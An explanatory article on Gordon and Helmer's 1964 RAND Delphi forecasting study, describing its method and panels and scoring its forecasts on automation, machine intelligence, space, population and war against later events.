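# Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND Delphi study: its forecasts of automation, intelligent machines and the wider world, and how they fared

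## How the 1964 study was carried out

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) is a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. It records what 82 scientists, engineers, economists, writers and others expected of the next fifty years and beyond. From mid-1963 to early 1964, Gordon and Helmer sent these people four rounds of questionnaires on scientific breakthroughs, world population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. In many of the questions, they asked for the year by which an event would have an even chance of having happened.

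Helmer was a German-born logician who had taken his doctorate in Berlin under the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and had worked at RAND since 1946. Gordon came from engineering and joined the forecasting study as a RAND consultant. He spent sixteen years at Douglas Aircraft and managed the third stage of the Saturn moon rocket, according to *A great gentle Giant has left us*, a tribute from The Millennium Project, a futures-research group he helped to found. RAND had begun at Douglas after the Second World War to advise the US Air Force. In a history of its work for the Air Force, RAND (1996) recalled that its founders wanted the institute to choose its own research subjects as far as possible. This left room for a study that covered the weather and the food supply as well as missiles.

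Gordon and Helmer observed that governments were already planning ten to fifty years ahead for schools, urban renewal, weapons and space exploration, and that every such plan depended on assumptions about what the world would be like by then. Planners could extend recent trends for the next five or ten years, but beyond that they had a "near-vacuum" of tested techniques. Gordon and Helmer argued that planners would use intuition about the distant future anyway, so it was better to collect it systematically from people who knew the subject. The experts' forecasts only had to be better than the casual guesses they replaced, and Gordon and Helmer claimed no reliability for the dates they obtained. They also accepted from the start that such a survey could narrow down the timing of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present, but could not uncover a breakthrough that nobody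 expected.

### The Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgment through repeated anonymous questionnaires, with a summary of the group's answers sent back between rounds. RAND researchers had first tried it in the early 1950s, when seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a given amount. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest in the first round, but only about three times the smallest in the last. Bernice Brown, who analysed the answers in Gordon and Helmer's study, gives this account in *Delphi Process* (1968) and describes their study as the method's first application to long-range forecasting.

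In *Delphi*, Norman Dalkey (1967), Helmer's partner in the bombing experiment, argued that the method reduces three problems with committees. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, whether or not that person knows the subject, much of the talk is irrelevant, and the pressure to agree rewards compromise. Anonymous written answers weaken the influence of the dominant talker, and passing feedback only through the experimenters filters out some of the irrelevant material. Because the group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, respondents can go on disagreeing to the end.

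### Panels and respondents

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. More than half had ties to RAND, 35 as staff and 7 as consultants, and the other 40 were outsiders. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, 9 social scientists, 5 writers, 4 operations analysts and one military officer. Those from outside the RAND staff who agreed to be named included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, the mathematician Richard Hamming and the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. The names appear in one alphabetical list without panel assignments, so nobody can attribute a particular forecast to Asimov or Clarke.

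Each of the six subjects had its own panel, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. Everyone got all six panels' questionnaires, with their own panel's on paper of a special colour. Some people also filled in other panels' questionnaires, and Gordon and Helmer counted them as members of those panels too. In all, 348 questionnaires came back at least partly completed, an average of 14.5 per panel per round.

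| Panel | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total | Members who answered all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 15 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 67 | 8% |
| Population | 12 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 42 | 17% |
| Automation | 10 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 54 | 15% |
| Space | 18 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 61 | 21% |
| War prevention | 18 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 60 | 19% |
| Weapons | 17 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 64 | 40% |
| All panels | 90 | 63 | 86 | 109 | 348 | |

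In the last column, the automation panel's 15% works out at four people out of 26, and the science panel's 8% at three out of 36. The share of members who answered only once ranged from 36% on the weapons panel to 53% on the war-prevention panel. On every panel except weapons, most of the people who answered the last questionnaire had missed at least one earlier round. By the same arithmetic, there were about 170 panel memberships among 82 people, so the average respondent answered for two panels. The panels were therefore loose, changing groups with a good deal of overlap.

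### Two questions, followed through the rounds

The science panel's first questionnaire was open-ended and asked respondents for inventions and breakthroughs they regarded as both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer asked about need because, if need drives invention, a list of needs might include some of the discontinuous advances that extrapolation misses. They condensed the replies into 49 items.

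In the second round, each respondent divided 100 percentage points for every item among a series of periods, from the mid-1960s to beyond 2013, according to how likely the event was to happen in each. From these figures Gordon and Helmer worked out the respondent's 50% date, or break-even date, which was the year by which the event had an even chance of having happened. The panel's forecast was its median date, the middle one of its members' 50% dates. The measure of agreement was the quartile range, the span that holds the middle half of those dates. For chemical control over heredity, the median was 1993 and the quartile range 1982 to 2033, so a quarter of the respondents put the even-chance year before 1982 and another quarter put it after 2033.

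Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel already agreed well enough on ten of the 49 items, so in the third round they announced those results and invited objections. They used their own discretion to pick 17 of the other 39 items for further questioning. They now asked respondents directly for a 50% date and a 90% date, by which they felt nearly sure, and asked anyone whose 50% date was unusually early or late to explain why. They also rewrote items that they suspected people had read in different ways. The fourth round repeated the process and added a summary of the majority view alongside the dissenters' reasons.

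The table follows two of the items from the second round to the fourth, with the wording slightly shortened.

| Round | Hereditary defects: what the panel read | Median date (quartile range) | Personality drugs: what the panel read | Median date (quartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | Popular use of personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) |
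| 3 | Possible chemical control over hereditary defects, through molecular engineering | 2000 (1989–2015) | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| 4 | Feasibility, not necessarily acceptance, of control over some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Widespread, widely accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, alcohol aside, to change specific personality characteristics | 1983 (1980–2000) |

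Answers to the item on heredity converged as the method's designers would have hoped. The item's wording narrowed from the control of heredity in general to the feasibility of controlling some hereditary defects. The median moved seven years and then did not change in the last round, while the quartile range shrank from 51 years to 26 and then to 20. Before that round, the panel read that the majority expected the event by 2000. It also read a minority's objection that the work would have to happen during embryonic development, when the foetus is out of reach, so doctors would first need a way to carry a pregnancy outside the body.

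The drug item is harder to interpret. Its median moved 67 years earlier in two rounds, from 2050 to 1983. Before the fourth round, the panel again saw a majority date of 2000, this time with a minority's reasons for expecting a wait of fifty years or more, which were that research on such drugs had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays. The median then moved 17 years earlier, although those reasons supported a later date. Perhaps the clearer wording brought out what people already believed. But at least twelve of the 23 people who returned the last questionnaire had not answered the second, so part of the shift may reflect who was replying. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians.

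### Convergence and spread

On all the dated questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first. The science panel's ranges narrowed to 0.60 of their original width, the weapons panel's to 0.61 and the space panel's to 0.63. The automation panel's ranges narrowed least, to 0.73.

These ratios slightly overstate the method's effect. They cover only the questions Gordon and Helmer chose to repeat. In the science panel, those were mostly the ones with wide first ranges, some of which would probably have narrowed whenever they were asked again. Question wording and panel membership also changed between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer listed ambiguous questions and unstable panels among the faults of their procedure. They did not claim that Delphi had produced more agreement than a round-table discussion would have,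 which they called a moot question. They defended the method for its lower cost and its freedom from oratory, but conceded that a summary of the group's opinions still exerts a mild, anonymous social pressure.

The spread of opinion followed a simple pattern. For events with a median date of about 2020 or earlier, the quartile range was on average as wide as the event was distant, and the median sat about a third of the way along it. If the median lies *x* years ahead, the range is therefore *x* years wide and begins *x*/3 before the median:

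- lower end: *x* − *x*/3 = 2*x*/3 years ahead
- upper end: *x* + 2*x*/3 = 5*x*/3 years ahead

An event with a median date of 2000 was 36 years away in 1964, so its range would typically have run from 24 to 60 years ahead, or from 1988 to 2024. Respondents who expected an event later than the median tended to differ from it by more than those who expected it sooner.

A quartile range measures how much people disagree, not how unsure each person is. The science, automation and space panels also gave 90% dates, which do indicate individual uncertainty. Among events with a 50% date no later than 2000, the 90% date was about 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% date, with most ratios between 1.6 and 2.0. Someone who gave an event an even chance by 1984, twenty years ahead, would typically have given it a 90% chance by 2000.

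By the two rules of thumb, the upper end of the quartile range lies at about 1.67 times the distance to the median, only slightly short of the 90% date at 1.8 times. A typical respondent therefore saw little more than a one-in-ten chance that the event would arrive later than the upper end of the panel's range. If an event did arrive later than that, or has not arrived at all, the forecast missed by a wide margin by the panel's own standards.

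### Two ways to score a forecast

The panels' measured accuracy depends heavily on the test used to score their forecasts. A forecast passes the occurrence test if the event has happened by the time of scoring. It passes the date test only if the event happened within the panel's quartile range.

Suppose a panel in 1964 had forecast self-heating coats, with a median date of 1976 and a quartile range of 1972 to 1984, and such coats had first reached the shops in 2005. Scored in 2026, the forecast would pass the occurrence test but fail the date test, because the coats came 21 years after the upper end of the range. A firm that had planned its factories around 1976 would have lost its money.

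Any forecast that passes the date test also passes the occurrence test, so a set of forecasts never scores higher on the date test. The occurrence test also becomes more lenient over time, because a forecast that fails it in 1990 may pass in 2020, whereas the date test's result is final once the range has ended. But the ranges widened with distance, so the date test typically allowed a window of about 12 years for an event 12 years ahead and about 36 years for an event 36 years ahead. This makes a distant forecast easier to get right than its median date alone suggests.

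## Forecasts about automation and intelligent machines, and what happened

### The question about machine intelligence

The automation panel's second questionnaire included computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never", so at least a quarter of the panel did not expect it to happen. For the third round, Gordon and Helmer replaced this item with a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests" and scores above 150. The panel's median date was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the fourth round, Gordon and Helmer added that comprehending a test meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range to 1984 to 2000.

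Gordon and Helmer offered this item as an example of the benefits of sharper wording, and the range did shrink from 40 years to 16 between the last two rounds. The last change clarified the question by telling respondents to consider only the machine's answers and ignore whether it understood anything. But the earlier change had replaced the original question with a much easier one. "Most significant intelligence on earth" compares the importance of machines with that of all humanity, while an IQ score only places one machine on a scale of individual people. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 2,300 scores above 150. The world had about 3.1 billion people in 1963, so about 1.3 million of them would have matched or outscored a machine that just passed the panel's test.

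Argument may also have contributed to the last shift. Before the fourth round, the panel read a minority view that the machine would arrive within twenty years, because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median then moved five years toward that view.

The science panel had considered almost the same question in its original form, with computing machines as the most significant source of intelligence on earth. After the second round, this was one of the ten items on which the panel largely agreed, in this case that it would not happen for decades, if ever. The item is missing from Gordon and Helmer's final list of 31 scientific breakthroughs, so the original question appears in neither panel's published forecasts. The IQ machine did appear in their sketch of the world in 2000, as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

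The IQ forecast fails the date test. In 2000, no computer could read an ordinary IQ test in English and answer it at anything near the level the panel had in mind. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply, made the basic skill common in the 2020s, and many can also interpret diagrams. The strongest models of 2026 solve research problems in mathematics far harder than anything on an IQ test. The forecast now seems to pass the occurrence test, about a quarter of a century after the range ended. The minority correctly identified pattern recognition as an obstacle, but researchers took much longer than twenty years to overcome it.

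An exact score above 150 would add little to this verdict. A sample of 2,000 people used to standardise a test will include only about one person at that level, so scores in this range are largely extrapolated. A model's training data may also have included the questions or close copies of them. These problems limit what the score can show about the machine's other abilities, but they do not count against the forecast, because the panel had agreed to judge the machine by its answers alone.

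Such a score also cannot answer the original question, which depends on what machines do in the world. A review of early AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, quotes a passage that suggests measuring instead how much machines contribute to discovery and to the design of their successors. The passage's writer imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then a "baby Newton". People could educate this last machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and the writer expected an explosive development in science to follow.

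### Computers as colleagues, and links to the brain

The science panel also considered eight possible trends in the organisation of science. One was the widespread use of intelligent machines, with computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves, which Gordon and Helmer counted among the ideas that had surprised them. They did not include it among the four trends that the panel thought both desirable and likely, which were automated retrieval of scientific information, more cooperation between disciplines, more basic research in government programmes and a broader scientific education. Many researchers now use AI models much as the item on intelligent machines described.

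The automation panel also expected factories to build computers that would acquire "motivation by education", possibly with individual differences between them. Its median date for this fell somewhere between 1979 and 1990. The phrase is too vague to score, although it loosely resembles how developers now train AI models instead of writing rules for their behaviour. Copies of a trained model, however, start out identical, without the individual differences the panel thought possible.

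Both panels considered a "man-machine symbiosis", in which a direct electromechanical link between the brain and a computer would extend a person's intelligence. The science panel's median date was 2020, with a quartile range from 1990 to never. The automation panel's was 2010, with a range from 1985 to 2600. Before its last round, the automation panel had read that most members expected the link "not in this century, if ever". Since 2004, people with paralysis have used brain implants to move a cursor, and later to type and to produce speech through a computer. These devices restore lost abilities, but nobody has yet used one to become more intelligent. The event has not happened, although both median dates have passed. One range spans 615 years and the other has no end, so the date test cannot settle whether the forecasts were right, and a planner could learn almost nothing from them.

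The science panel was even more doubtful about education by recording information directly on the brain, with a median forecast of the year 2600 and a range from 1997 to never. In a short RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) reported that Pentagon researchers had done this with mice but nobody had done it with people.

### The other automation forecasts

Gordon and Helmer published 25 forecasts from the automation panel in order of median date, but printed exact years for only five. The table gives exact medians and quartile ranges where they exist. For the other forecasts, it gives the years between which the median must lie, based on the nearest dated forecasts before and after.

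| Forecast | Median date (quartile range) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive tracking of all aircraft | 1974 (1970–1977) | Computerised radar spread in the 1970s, but light aircraft outside controlled airspace can still fly untracked |
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit | Between 1974 and 1979 | Card networks began electronic checks in the 1970s |
| Office automation displacing 25% of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Many clerical jobs disappeared, but total employment grew |
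| Automated searching of legal information | Between 1974 and 1979 | The Lexis search service opened in 1973 |
| Language translators with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Fluent machine translation arrived in the mid-2010s |
| Automated rapid transit | Between 1974 and 1979 | London's Victoria line opened with automatically driven trains in 1968 |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Computers set air fares, reorder stock and grant credit, but people still do most high-level planning |
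| Electronic aids such as radar for the blind and powered limbs | Between 1979 and 1990 | US regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984; radar for the blind never became common |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 | Experimental programs date from the 1970s; in 2018 US regulators authorised an AI system that detects an eye disease without a doctor's reading |
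| Robots for housework, refuse collection and sewer inspection | Between 1979 and 1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners sold widely from the 2000s; general household robots are not in wide use |
| Computerised tax collection with access to all business records | Between 1979 and 1990 | Tax offices use computers throughout, but without such complete access |
| A universal language arising from automated communication | Between 1990 and 2010 | None has arisen |
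| Legislation by automated public vote | Between 1990 and 2010 | No country makes its laws this way |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | Between 1990 and 2010 | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020; automated highways remain experiments |
| Newspapers sent by facsimile and printed at home | Between 1990 and 2010 | Readers got newspapers on screens instead, from the 1990s |
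| International agreements guaranteeing economic minimums for everyone | 2024 (2018–2100) | No worldwide guarantee exists |
| Centralised wiretapping, possibly at random | 2024 or later | Disclosures in 2013 revealed bulk collection of phone records and internet traffic by US intelligence |

The remaining forecasts are harder to score because each development came about gradually. The panel expected investment in computers for industrial process control to have grown tenfold by 1974 at the latest. It expected simple and sophisticated teaching machines, automatic libraries and the acceptance of education as a respectable pastime between 1974 and 1979. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they should not have asked for one date for such developments.

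The panel did best with tasks that an institution could organise around a computer. A bank already kept its accounts as numbers, a legal database only had to find words, and an underground train ran on a closed track. The panel's median dates for automated translation and legal searching fell in the same five years, but translating well requires dealing with ambiguity and context, which finding words does not. The science panel was even more optimistic, with a median for automated translation between 1971 and 1975. In 1966, a US government advisory committee found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive, and funding dwindled. Bauman counts automated translators and grammar assistants among the predictions that came true. That is right if the test is only whether they happened, but a planner who had relied on the 1970s dates for translation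 would have been about forty years early.

Housework and driving have been hard to automate for a related reason. A household robot has to cope with whatever people leave on the floor, and a self-driving car with whatever other drivers do. The panel expected robot servants well before automobile autopilots, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, while the domestic robots in common use mostly clean floors. Gordon and Helmer seem to have been unsure about household robots. They included many "menial robot services" in their picture of 2000, but listed household robots again among the things that might exist by 2100.

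Some panelists, in the minority, expected automated medical diagnosis to take more than 25 years, because some symptoms are hard to quantify and because bacteria and viruses adapt, so any automated method would need constant revision. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its choices for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's doctors. Hospitals never adopted it for routine use. The minority was right about the delay, but MYCIN handled infections well enough in testing. It was impractical in hospitals because doctors would have had to type in the patient's details and someone would have had to answer for mistakes.

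Before the last round, the panel read that most members thought a universal language was feasible but would never develop, because automation would make it less necessary. Yet Gordon and Helmer wrote in their picture of 2000 that one would have evolved. The majority's reasoning was better than that forecast, since cheap machine translation has removed much of the need.

The wiretapping forecast was one of the few about automation that proved too late. The panel read that the majority had answered "never", and the item finished last on the list, but large-scale interception was under way years before 2024. The main obstacle to such surveillance was legal and political more than technical.

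### Unemployment and the countermeasures

The panel answered these questions at a time of public alarm about automation. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) reports that Francis Sayre, dean of Washington Cathedral, found automation more worrying than nuclear war. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan was enthusiastic, and compared people in an automated world to Adam in Eden, who only had to name things. Both optimists and pessimists expected the change to be revolutionary.

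In the second questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel whether the drive towards automation was likely to cause a revolutionary social upheaval, and what could preserve the benefits while limiting unemployment. Almost everyone regarded unemployment from automation as a very serious problem. A third of the panel expected social upheavals, but the majority thought suitable measures, taken in advance or at least afterwards, would prevent severe disruption.

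The members proposed ten measures and rated how effective each would be against unemployment, how desirable it was and how likely governments were to adopt it. The table lists the measures in the order Gordon and Helmer ranked them, with their average ratings.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create new types of employment | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
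| Retrain people who lose their jobs to automation | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| All-out vocational training | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Education for better use of leisure | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions, including parts of the US | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Two compulsory years of education after high school | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
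| Legislation cutting the working week by 20% | Minor to moderate | Neutral to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Massive public works programmes like those of the 1930s | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
| Legislation lowering the retirement age by five years | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
| Legislation protecting household and service jobs from automation | None to minor | Negative | Minor |

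The majority's confidence is hard to reconcile with these ratings. No measure averaged "high" for effectiveness, and the closest, the creation of new types of employment, is more a description of success than a policy. The panel thought retraining the most likely to be adopted but only moderately effective. Perhaps the members expected several measures to work together, although they rated each one separately. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised by the panel's almost complete acceptance of the need for "regulative legislation", yet the three measures explicitly framed as legislation ranked seventh, ninth and last.

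Gordon and Helmer's own warning went much further than the majority view. They wrote that automation might reshape industrial societies "perhaps beyond recognition". An automated economy would probably need only the very ablest people to manage it, and robots would take over many services. Earning a living might become a privilege, and society might have to invent leisure activities to give meaning to the "economically useless" lives of most people. They called for far-sighted and "profoundly revolutionary" measures, and suggested that society might have to protect services from automation and give them social status, a measure their panel had just rated last and judged undesirable.

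At least one respondent rejected the premise, writing that the levels of technology and employment were unrelated and that technological change was no faster than it had been over the previous hundred years.

Employment figures over the following sixty years support this respondent's view rather than Gordon and Helmer's. The panel's forecast for office automation implied that about 18 million American workers would be displaced by the late 1970s, if "current work force" meant the US work force in 1964. Instead, the number of Americans in civilian jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 99 million in 1979 and 161 million in 2024. The unemployment rate was 5.2% in 1964 and 4.0% in 2024. The population also grew, but the share of adults with jobs rose too, from about 56% to 60%, because more women took paid work. The share of men with jobs fell. A great deal of displacement doesn't show up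 in these totals, since a typist who lost her job in 1985 and a programmer who found one that year cancel out. Robotics has eliminated some jobs, as Bauman notes, but most people did not become economically useless.

A warning can also turn out wrong because people heed it. Gordon and Helmer said that they wanted to show where a major effort was needed to avoid disaster, not to prophesy doom. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) mainly emphasized how forecasting helps to shape society and used his specific forecasts for 2000 as illustrations. But a heeded warning does not seem to explain the employment record, because employment grew without the revolutionary measures that Gordon and Helmer had called for. France lowered its pension age from 65 to 60 in 1983 and cut its legal working week from 39 hours to 35 in 2000, but it later raised the pension age again. The United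 States raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. A few countries have experimented with basic incomes, as Bauman observes, without making them the foundation of their economies.

The figures for 2024 are weak evidence about what comes next. The office machines of the 1970s and 1980s took over particular tasks, such as typing a clean copy or adding up a column, and people still did the rest of the job. AI systems that can carry out long office tasks on their own came into wide use only after 2024, so sixty years of employment growth don't directly test their effect.

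## Forecasts about science, space, population and war, and the overall record

### Ten forecasts under both tests

Most of the dated forecasts outside automation came from the science and space panels. The table shows how ten of them did on the occurrence test and on the stricter date test, which a forecast passes only if the event happened within the panel's quartile range. The two on satellites and ballistic transport came from the space panel, and the other eight came from the science panel. The ten are not a random sample, so the number of passes is not an estimate of the whole study's accuracy.

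| Forecast | Median date (quartile range) | What happened | Occurrence test | Date test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 (1967–1970) | Intelsat satellites covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans by July 1969 | Pass | Pass |
| Effective fertility control by oral contraceptive or other simple, inexpensive means | 1970 (1970–1983) | US regulators approved the pill in 1960 | Pass | Fail (too early) |
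| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 (1970–1978) | DuPont began selling the fibre Kevlar in the early 1970s | Pass | Pass |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Forecasts have improved gradually ever since | Pass | Depends on "reliable" |
| Widely accepted drugs to change personality characteristics | 1983 (1980–2000) | Valium went on sale in 1963 and Prozac in the late 1980s | Depends on "personality" | Depends on "personality" |
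| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station runs on fusion | Fail | Fail |
| Limited control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 (1987–2000) | Cloud seeding can add some rain or snow, but nobody can substantially change a region's weather | Fail | Fail |
| Biochemical general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | Each vaccine still protects against one disease or a few | Fail | Fail |
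| Feasibility of controlling some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | In 2000, French doctors reported successful gene therapy for boys born without a working immune system | Pass | Pass |
| Commercial global ballistic transport | 2000 (1985–never) | No such service exists | Fail so far | Open |

Five of the ten clearly pass the occurrence test, but only three clearly pass the date test.

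Whether the science panel's prediction about weather forecasts came true on time depends on what "reliable" means. After the second round, Gordon and Helmer told the panel that it largely agreed on reliable forecasts "not within 5 but within 35 years", but they never said how far ahead or how often a forecast had to be right. A five-day forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980. The prediction could be considered on time if it meant dependable forecasts for the next day, but dependable forecasts for the next week took decades longer.

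The gene therapy forecast was right only because it predicted feasibility rather than an approved treatment. Some of the French patients later developed leukaemia because of the treatment, and European regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2012, just outside the panel's range. The immunization forecast failed because the published item refers to a general biochemical defence against bacteria and viruses, which nobody has developed. On a looser reading, it would have succeeded. Before the last round, the panel read that the majority expected extensive, though not necessarily universal, immunization in about 20 to 40 years. By 1990, about three-quarters of the world's infants received the full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, up from about a fifth in 1980.

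Three panels also considered weather control, each defining it differently. The science panel meant a substantial effect on regional weather, the space panel meant highly reliable rainmaking from certain types of cloud, and the weapons panel meant only weather manipulation "for military purposes". From 1967 to 1972, the US Air Force seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to muddy enemy supply routes. This arguably meets the weapons panel's definition, although it is unclear how much extra rain fell.

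The fusion forecast was wrong however it is worded, since Gordon and Helmer's picture of 2000 included fusion as a source of energy. By the panels' usual ratio between 50% and 90% dates, someone who gave fusion an even chance of arriving by 1986 would have given it a 90% chance of arriving by about 2004. In 2022, an American laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times that output from the electricity grid.

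The contraceptive pill had been on the American market for four years when RAND published the forecast. The science panel's questionnaires referred to large-scale fertility control, so the respondents may have been thinking of worldwide use, which did grow rapidly in the 1970s. Several other items described things that already existed. The panel read that desalination was "already accomplished in certain areas", and that doctors were using artificial heart valves and electronic pacemakers. The panel could still forecast how cheap or common these things would become, but the published items rarely gave a price or a number of users.

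### The space programme that nobody funded

Gordon and Helmer forecast that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, people would have flown past Mars and Venus, and laboratories would be operating in deep space. Rockets with nuclear-reactor and ion engines would be becoming available. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars and would be making rocket propellant on the Moon. Twelve American astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, but nobody has landed there since, and nobody has travelled to another planet.

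The space panel gave very narrow date ranges for events within the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. This was understandable in 1963, when the United States had committed itself to a Moon landing by the end of the decade and NASA's budget was rising steeply. The budget peaked in 1966 at about 4.4% of federal spending and had fallen to about 1% by 1975. In 1969, a group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a lunar base and a landing on Mars, possibly in the 1980s. President Nixon approved only the space shuttle, which first flew in 1981. The panel had in effect assumed that governments would keep paying for ambitious space programs after the race to the Moon ended.

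Money was often a bigger obstacle than technology, as it was for nuclear engines. American engineers ran reactor engines on test stands in Nevada during the 1960s, but the government cancelled the programme in 1973, when there was no longer a Mars expedition that would use them. In an early questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer had asked the space panel how its dates would change if the Russians cooperated or if the space effort were sharply reduced. The published forecasts give only one date for each event, so a planner could not see how much the dates depended on the budget.

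Some panelists did foresee the problem of cost. The panel's median date for making propellant on the Moon was 1990, with a range of 1980 to 2020. A minority correctly expected it to take at least fifty years, if it ever happened, because transporting the machinery would be prohibitively expensive. By contrast, the minority view on ballistic transport was that a service would begin before 2000, at least for mail, military purposes and remote areas such as the polar regions.

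The panel also underestimated how far unmanned spaceflight would get ahead of manned spaceflight. In its list, ordered by median date, a manned landing on Mars came before unmanned probes leaving the solar system, and a permanent Mars base came before a Pluto fly-by. Two unmanned craft have since made such flights: Pioneer 10 passed beyond the outermost planet in 1983, and New Horizons flew past Pluto in 2015. The Pluto item passes the occurrence test as worded, but Gordon and Helmer's description of 2100 includes manned flights past Pluto, which have not happened.

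### World population

The population panel expected growth to slow much sooner than it did. The table compares the panel's medians with current United Nations figures and with a simple extrapolation from the 1963 population of 3.1 billion, growing at 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s.

| Year | Panel | Steady 2% growth | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion | 4.7 billion | 4.8 billion |
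| 2000 | 5.1 billion | 6.5 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2100 | About 8 billion | 47 billion | 10.2 billion (projected) |

The panel's population forecast was about 10% too low for 1984 and 18% too low for 2000, and the panel foresaw only about two-thirds of the growth between 1963 and 2000. The world's population reached 8 billion in 2022. Isaac Asimov, one of the study's respondents, came closer with his own 1964 estimate of 6.5 billion for 2014. The actual figure was about 7.1 billion, according to Scientific American.

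Gordon and Helmer noted that the panel's whole quartile range lay below a simple extrapolation of past growth. They were surprised by the panel's confidence that the curve would begin to level off within a generation, and wondered whether the forecasts would have remained "quite so optimistic" after another round or two spent examining the reasons. The extrapolation was more accurate for both 1984 and 2000. In a retrospective analysis of long-term forecasts, Mullins reports that earlier reviews of technology forecasting similarly found forecasts made from quantitative information more accurate than those made by other methods.

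But under the extrapolation, growth never slows. For 2024 it gives 10.4 billion people, about 2.2 billion too many. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2000 and 2100 gives 5.8 billion, about 2.4 billion too few. The two methods were about equally wrong for 2024, but the panel's figure for 2100 is far more plausible. The panel was right that growth would slow without a worldwide famine, but wrong about the timing.

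The panel's estimates of births and deaths help to explain the error. In an early round, the middle half of the panel put the annual death rate in 2050 at 10 or more per thousand people, but the world's rate fell below 10 in the 1980s. The panel's median birth rate for 2050 was 20 per thousand, which the world reached around 2010. Both rates fell decades earlier than the panel expected, but the death rate fell first, and in the meantime the population grew faster than the panel had forecast.

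The respondents thought the acceptance of birth control was the hardest influence on population to predict, and most thought that food shortages would keep the death rate from falling as far as medicine allowed. A minority predicted famine. The science panel expected synthetic protein to add to the food supply and ocean farms to eventually provide at least 20% of the world's food. Most of the extra food came instead from higher yields of familiar crops on land. World cereal production more than tripled between 1961 and 2020, while the population grew about two and a half times.

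### War and weapons

Gordon and Helmer asked the war-prevention panel in June 1963 and again in January 1964 how likely another major war was. The median for the next 10 years was 10% both times, and no one who answered twice raised their estimate for that period. For the next 25 years, Gordon and Helmer gave the median as 25% in their summary but 20% in their later comments. The two figures may come from different rounds, because the panel's estimates fell between June and January. During those months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

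Gordon and Helmer also put the chance of reaching 1984 without a third world war at 80% to 85%. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance of war over 25 years implies an 84% chance of avoiding it for the first 20, and a 25% chance implies 79%. The 20% figure therefore fits their 1984 estimate slightly better.

No such war happened before either period ended, in 1974 and 1989. That cannot refute the forecast, because a 25% chance of war leaves a 75% chance of peace, but it is some evidence. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of war at 25% and another at 1%. They would have given peace probabilities of 0.75 and 0.99, so the outcome favours the second forecaster by about 1.3 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now be about 57% confident in the lower estimate. If the first forecaster had said 90% instead, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Checking a figure such as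 25% would require many comparable forecasts, to see whether about a quarter of the events happened, and the Cold War provides only one case.

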